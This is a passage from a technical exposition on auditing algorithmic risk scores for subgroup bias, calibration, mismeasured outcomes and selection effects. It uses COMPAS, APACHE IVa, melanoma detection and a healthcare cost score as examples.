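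The rates in each column don't match perfectly either. The four-point difference among flagged defendants has a p-value of about 0.05. Among defendants COMPAS didn't flag, 35 percent of black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In both columns, black defendants were more likely to have a new arrest than white defendants with the same label, so these comparisons don't suggest that the labels overstated black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. Part of the difference probably comes from the cut-off, because each label covers several scores and black defendants generally had higher ones.

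ProPublica also estimated how quickly defendants reoffended. Among those with low scores, black defendants reoffended at about 1.32 times the rate of white defendants, but among those with high scores (8 to 10) the ratio was 1.09. The estimated rate at high scores was 3.0 times the rate at low scores for black defendants and 3.6 times for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score performs differently by race, although the p-value for this difference was 0.057.

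ProPublica used a logistic regression to compare defendants of the same age range, sex, charge level, number of prior offences and later arrest record. The odds of a flag were 1.61 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica's published figure, that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, applies only to men aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no new arrest. Among these men, the chance of a flag is about 18 percent for white defendants and 26 percent for black defendants. Like Chouldechova's adjusted ratio, the regression can't identify a subgroup where the difference is larger.

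### What the CBS scans found in COMPAS

Boxer and colleagues used all four CBS scans to search for such subgroups among 6,172 of these defendants. They looked only for differences that disadvantage the protected group. The separation scans covered defendants who did not reoffend, and the sufficiency scan of decisions covered flagged defendants.

| Protected group | Scan | Subgroup found | Rate in subgroup | Rate in matching subgroup | Score |
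|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Separation of decisions | Men | 0.44 | 0.19 | 100.9 |
| Black | Separation of probabilities | Men | 0.45 | 0.35 | 41.9 |
| Black | Sufficiency of probabilities | Women | 0.37 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| Black | Sufficiency of decisions | 25 or over, at most five prior offences | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| Under 25 | Separation of decisions | Charged with felonies | 0.55 | 0.29 | 149.2 |
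| Under 25 | Separation of probabilities | Charged with felonies | 0.52 | 0.39 | 114.1 |
| 25 or over | Sufficiency of probabilities | Men with at most five prior offences | 0.35 | 0.59 | 92.6 |
| 25 or over | Sufficiency of decisions | Men with at most five prior offences | 0.52 | 0.67 | 52.9 |

The rates are false positive rates for separation of decisions, average predictions for separation of probabilities, and reoffending rates for sufficiency. They are raw rates, while the scores also account for the covariates and, for sufficiency, the prediction or decision. This difference explains the third row, where Black women reoffended slightly more often than other women but slightly less often than CBS estimated given their COMPAS scores.

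For black defendants, the separation scans found highly significant differences and the sufficiency scans found none. These results agree with both sides of the original dispute. The scans also found that the gap in false positive rates was somewhat larger among men (0.44 versus 0.19) than among all defendants (0.42 versus 0.20).

Matching on age, charge and prior offences accounts for only part of the gap among men. The CBS score of 100.9 for 1,168 black men implies an expected false positive rate of very roughly 0.25 to 0.3, compared with an observed rate of 0.44. The remaining gap could still reflect real differences in risk, because COMPAS uses many questionnaire answers that are missing from the audit data.

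Both kinds of scan produced large scores for age, but the biases they indicate run in opposite directions. The separation scans indicate a bias against young defendants, since those who did not reoffend received higher predictions than similar older defendants who also did not reoffend. The sufficiency scans indicate a bias against older men with at most five prior offences, who reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and scores. Lowering the older men's predictions to match their outcomes would reduce the sufficiency violation but widen the gap that disadvantages young defendants.

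The raw reoffending rates of 0.35 for older men and 0.59 for younger men exaggerate the sufficiency violation because younger men tended to have higher scores. The score of 92.6 for the 2,867 older men implies an expected rate of roughly 0.47, so their odds of reoffending were about 0.6 times what CBS predicted, which is still a large error.

Base rates help explain the separation result. About 56 percent of defendants under 25 reoffended, compared with 43 percent of older defendants. (Boxer and colleagues give 46 percent for the older group, but that is the rate for all defendants.) A calibrated score would therefore produce more false positives among younger defendants.

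### Prior offences

Zhang and Neill scanned the same 6,172 defendants twice, first with predictions based on the COMPAS score alone and then with prior offences added.

| Model | Subgroup | People | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score only | No prior offences | 2,085 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS score only | More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Score and prior offences | Men under 25 | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
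| Score and prior offences | Women charged with misdemeanours who had certain scores | 202 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

If everyone in a subgroup had received its average prediction, the multiplier that best corrected the predicted odds would be about 0.67 for people with no prior offences and 1.71 for people with more than five. Two defendants with the same COMPAS score can therefore have quite different risks. A judge who knew their records could predict better than someone who saw only the score.

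The result for young men supports the CBS finding about age, because predictions that are too low for younger men and predictions that are too high for older men both understate the difference in risk between them. ProPublica found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. COMPAS therefore seems to give age a lot of weight, but not enough to match the recorded outcomes of men with few prior offences.

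The finding about women is weaker. Its p-value is 0.035, and the subgroup includes only five of the ten scores, with no obvious pattern to which five. This suggests that the search partly fitted chance variation. Zhang and Neill found no significant error by race.

The 2026 version of CBS by Boxer and colleagues adds an audit of a model trained on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The paper reports statistically significant biases in subgroups defined by several attributes at once. With so few applicants, these subgroups are small, so the size of each bias is hard to estimate.

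### Predicted deaths in intensive care

Modenesi and colleagues audited APACHE IVa, a score that estimates an intensive-care patient's chance of dying in hospital. Hospitals use it to compare their actual death rates with the rates expected given their patients' condition. The data cover 91,713 stays at 147 hospitals. The researchers grouped similar patients at some hospitals and tested the score on 20,923 stays at 40 others.

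| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Difference in percentage points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% | 2.9 (0.9 to 4.8) |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% | 3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% | 4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |

The low-risk pocket contained half of the stays. A hospital that treated only such patients would have fewer than half as many deaths as the score predicted, and could mistake the score's error for excellent care. Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not solve this, because it would make predictions too low for the moderate-risk pocket.

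The evidence is firmer for the low-risk subgroup than for ventilated patients. Modenesi and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the outcomes, and their simulations suggest that it needs a stricter significance threshold because patients at the same hospital are not independent. The result for ventilated patients is no longer significant under that threshold.

The comparison between groups was much less informative. Black patients made up 11 percent of the data, and only two pockets had enough of them to test. The audit found no significant gap between black and white patients. It could not compare Hispanic and white patients because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in the equivalent of about four hospitals.

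The researchers also audited a model they had trained. For pockets containing 97.6 percent of black patients' stays, they could rule out an average gap of more than five percentage points. This limit is useful but loose, because only about 8 percent of patients die.

A briefer audit of two chest X-ray classifiers also found errors that canceled out. Overall, neither classifier's predicted probabilities of fluid around the lung were detectably too high or too low. But both classifiers' predictions were 23 to 28 percentage points too low in a subset containing 3 percent of the images, and five to eight points too high in another. The audit detected no gap between women and men, but 53 percent of women's images were in subsets with too little data to compare them.

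### Skin cancer detection

Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, audited the program that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from photographs. They used 10,982 competition images from six centres, including 261 of melanomas, and 603 images from a New York cancer hospital, including 95 of melanomas.

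The competition ranked programs by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a program gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless lesion. The winner's AUROC was 0.949 on the competition images and 0.850 on the hospital images. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A program can therefore win even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

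Dominique and colleagues tested the probabilities with the cumulative-sum test described earlier, which checks whether any subgroup is miscalibrated. They set the tolerance to zero and ran separate tests for predicted risks that were too high and too low.

| Images | Statistic for overestimated risk | Statistic for underestimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 127.33 | 8.45 |
| Hospital | 9.26 | 9.51 |

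All four results were statistically significant. The statistics depend on the number of people affected as well as the size of the errors, so they don't measure how far off a typical prediction was. A large audit with a tolerance of zero can also reject a model for errors too small to affect treatment.

The large statistic for overestimation may partly reflect the training data, to which the developers added images from earlier competitions to increase the proportion of melanomas. A model trained on such data tends to overestimate the probability of melanoma where it is rarer. Only 2.4 percent of the competition images showed melanomas, compared with 16 percent of the hospital images, where the two statistics were almost equal.

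Dominique and colleagues then shuffled each attribute to see how much the statistic fell. Apart from shuffling the prediction itself, shuffling age lowered it most in all four tests. This suggests that the errors vary with age, but it doesn't identify which age group had the largest errors or compare groups that are otherwise similar.

Skin type did not appear to matter much, but the audit provides almost no evidence about patients with dark skin. Dermatologists divide skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight. The hospital data included 22 images of type IV and none of types V and VI, the two darkest. The competition data did not record skin type.

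### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

An audit can also mislead if the recorded outcome is the wrong one to test against. American health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for care-management programs, which give extra help to people with serious health needs. Such tools affect about 200 million people a year, according to a 2019 estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues found that one of these scores predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was.

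Modenesi and colleagues explain that the risk score was approximately calibrated for cost across racial groups, but black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. The score therefore understated black patients' needs, and an audit that used cost as the outcome could not detect this understatement.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a score predicts high cost, and that 40 percent of patients in each group who receive a prediction of 0.4 have high costs. Sufficiency holds at that prediction. Suppose also that only ill patients have high costs, and that 80 percent of ill patients in the comparison group have them, compared with only 50 percent in the protected group. Among patients with this prediction, 0.4/0.8 = 50 percent of the comparison group are ill, compared with 0.4/0.5 = 80 percent of the protected group. A program that admits patients by score would treat the two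 groups as equally needy at this prediction.

Modenesi and colleagues audited the score against a second outcome, the number of chronic conditions a patient had. They used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had generated from the original records. The synthetic data covered 48,784 patient-years, 11 percent of them for black patients. They converted the score to a predicted number of conditions, then grouped patients into five pockets using 148 attributes from the previous year, excluding race and sex.

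Overall, the converted score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the actual average of 1.36, but it was wrong in all five subgroups. It predicted 0.78 too few conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in the other four subgroups. With a different grouping, the researchers found a very ill subgroup, 3 percent of the data, for whom the score predicted 4.3 conditions when the actual average was 7.7.

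The score underpredicted black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients' conditions. The pockets separate two sources of this gap:

- Black patients were more often in the pocket where the score predicted too low for both groups. It contained 49 percent of black patients' records and 33 percent of white patients' records.
- Within that pocket, the score still underpredicted black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients' conditions.

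The two sources need different fixes. Better predictions for very ill patients of all races would reduce the first, but not necessarily the second, which is a difference between patients with similar medical histories.

To isolate the effect of the predicted outcome, the researchers trained two models of the same type on the same attributes, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of conditions. The black–white gap was 0.47 conditions smaller for the model that predicted conditions. That model had no significant gap in any pocket, although a small overall gap of 0.13 remained.

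The choice of outcome also created a gap between women and men, which checking only race would not have revealed. The model trained on cost overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the model trained on conditions had no such gap.

These figures come from synthetic records, so they are not estimates for the original patients. The second outcome could also be biased, because a chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. If black patients had less access to doctors, the count would understate their illness and the true gap would be larger.

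### Arrests as a record of crime

COMPAS audits have a similar problem, because new arrests depend on policing as well as reoffending. An auditor can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how much unequal arrest rates would change the results.

This example uses the counts from the COMPAS dispute. It assumes that everyone with a new arrest reoffended, and that a reoffender's chance of arrest doesn't depend on their COMPAS score. The number of reoffenders in each cell is then the number of arrests divided by that chance. The second row of the table assumes that police arrest 90 percent of black reoffenders and 80 percent of white reoffenders.

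| Assumption | Reoffended, among flagged: black | Reoffended, among flagged: white | False positive rate: black | False positive rate: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest every reoffender | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Police arrest 90% and 80% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The sufficiency result changes direction between the two rows. Flagged black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged white defendants in the first row, but slightly less often in the second. The two rates would be equal if black reoffenders were about 6.5 percent more likely to be arrested than white reoffenders. An auditor who thinks the difference in arrest likelihood is larger than that cannot use the arrest data to conclude that flagged black defendants reoffend at least as often as flagged white defendants.

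The gap in false positive rates barely changes, from 0.21 to 0.23, because the original gap was so large. Separation tests are not always this stable. A different assumption, such as that police arrest people with high scores more readily, could change the false positive rates much more.

An auditor can also repeat the test with arrests for violent offences, as Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest. ProPublica used these arrests to examine COMPAS's separate score for violent crime among 4,020 defendants, 652 of whom had one. Holding the same attributes fixed as before, the odds of a medium or high score were 1.93 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, compared with 1.61 times for the general score. ProPublica found no significant racial difference in how strongly the violence score predicted violent reoffending. The pattern from the original dispute therefore doesn't depend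 only on arrests for minor offences. But this comparison changes the score as well as the outcome, and with only 652 cases the test has less power to detect a violation of sufficiency.

### Data that include the wrong people

Correctly recorded outcomes can still mislead if some people were more likely than others to be included in the data. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that, in this case, neither comparing a model's performance between groups nor testing conditional independence is reliably valid without explicit assumptions about how people were selected.

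What goes wrong depends on what influences a person's chance of being included. The table assumes that everyone has some chance.

| A person's chance of inclusion depends on | Test of sufficiency | Test of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Group only | Still valid | Still valid |
| Outcome only | Still valid, but calibration appears wrong | Still valid |
| Outcome and group | Can be wrong | Still valid |
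| Prediction and group | Still valid | Can be wrong |

In the third row, selection multiplies the odds of the outcome by different factors in the two groups, which can create a difference or hide a real one. This doesn't affect separation, because everyone with the same outcome in the same group had the same chance of inclusion.

The fourth row could arise with COMPAS. Defendants who stay in jail can't reoffend outside it, so an auditor might exclude them. If judges detain people with high scores, and do so more often in one group, those released from that group will have lower scores than the group as a whole. Comparing false positive rates will then make the score look more favorable to that group than it is. The sufficiency test remains valid only if judges rely only on the score and the group. A judge who also detains people who seem dangerous for other reasons will change the outcome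 rate among those released with a given score.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in building the two-year COMPAS file kept too many people who had reoffended, so the data were selected partly by outcome. Applying a consistent cut-off date lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The 6,172 defendants in the CBS and Bias Scan audits come from the same file and have a similarly high rate of 45.5 percent.

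The error multiplied the overall odds of reoffending by about 1.45. If it raised the odds by the same factor for black and white defendants at every score, the correct reoffending rates among flagged defendants would be about 54 percent for black defendants and 50 percent for white, instead of 63 and 59. The false positive rates would not change. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* likewise finds that the error changes predictive values substantially but false positive and false negative rates only a little. A judge who used the published figures would overestimate the risk of flagged defendants in both groups, but the comparison between the groups would stay about the same.

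Selection is easier to detect when it affects only a model's training data. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (2023) analyses how biased sampling in one subgroup's training data biases the model's predictions, which Bias Scan can then detect by comparing predictions with outcomes. For example, if the sampling doubles the subgroup's odds of the outcome, a flexible model will learn odds that are twice the true odds. Multiplying the predicted odds by 0.5 then gives the best fit to representative test data. If the test data were collected in the same biased way, the best multiplier is 1 and the scan finds no bias.

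An auditor should therefore find out how people entered the test data and state the assumption behind the conclusion. For a COMPAS audit, the assumption could be that inclusion did not depend on both race and reoffending. If arrest records or detention decisions make this doubtful, the auditor can divide one group's odds by a range of plausible factors and report the smallest that would reverse the result.
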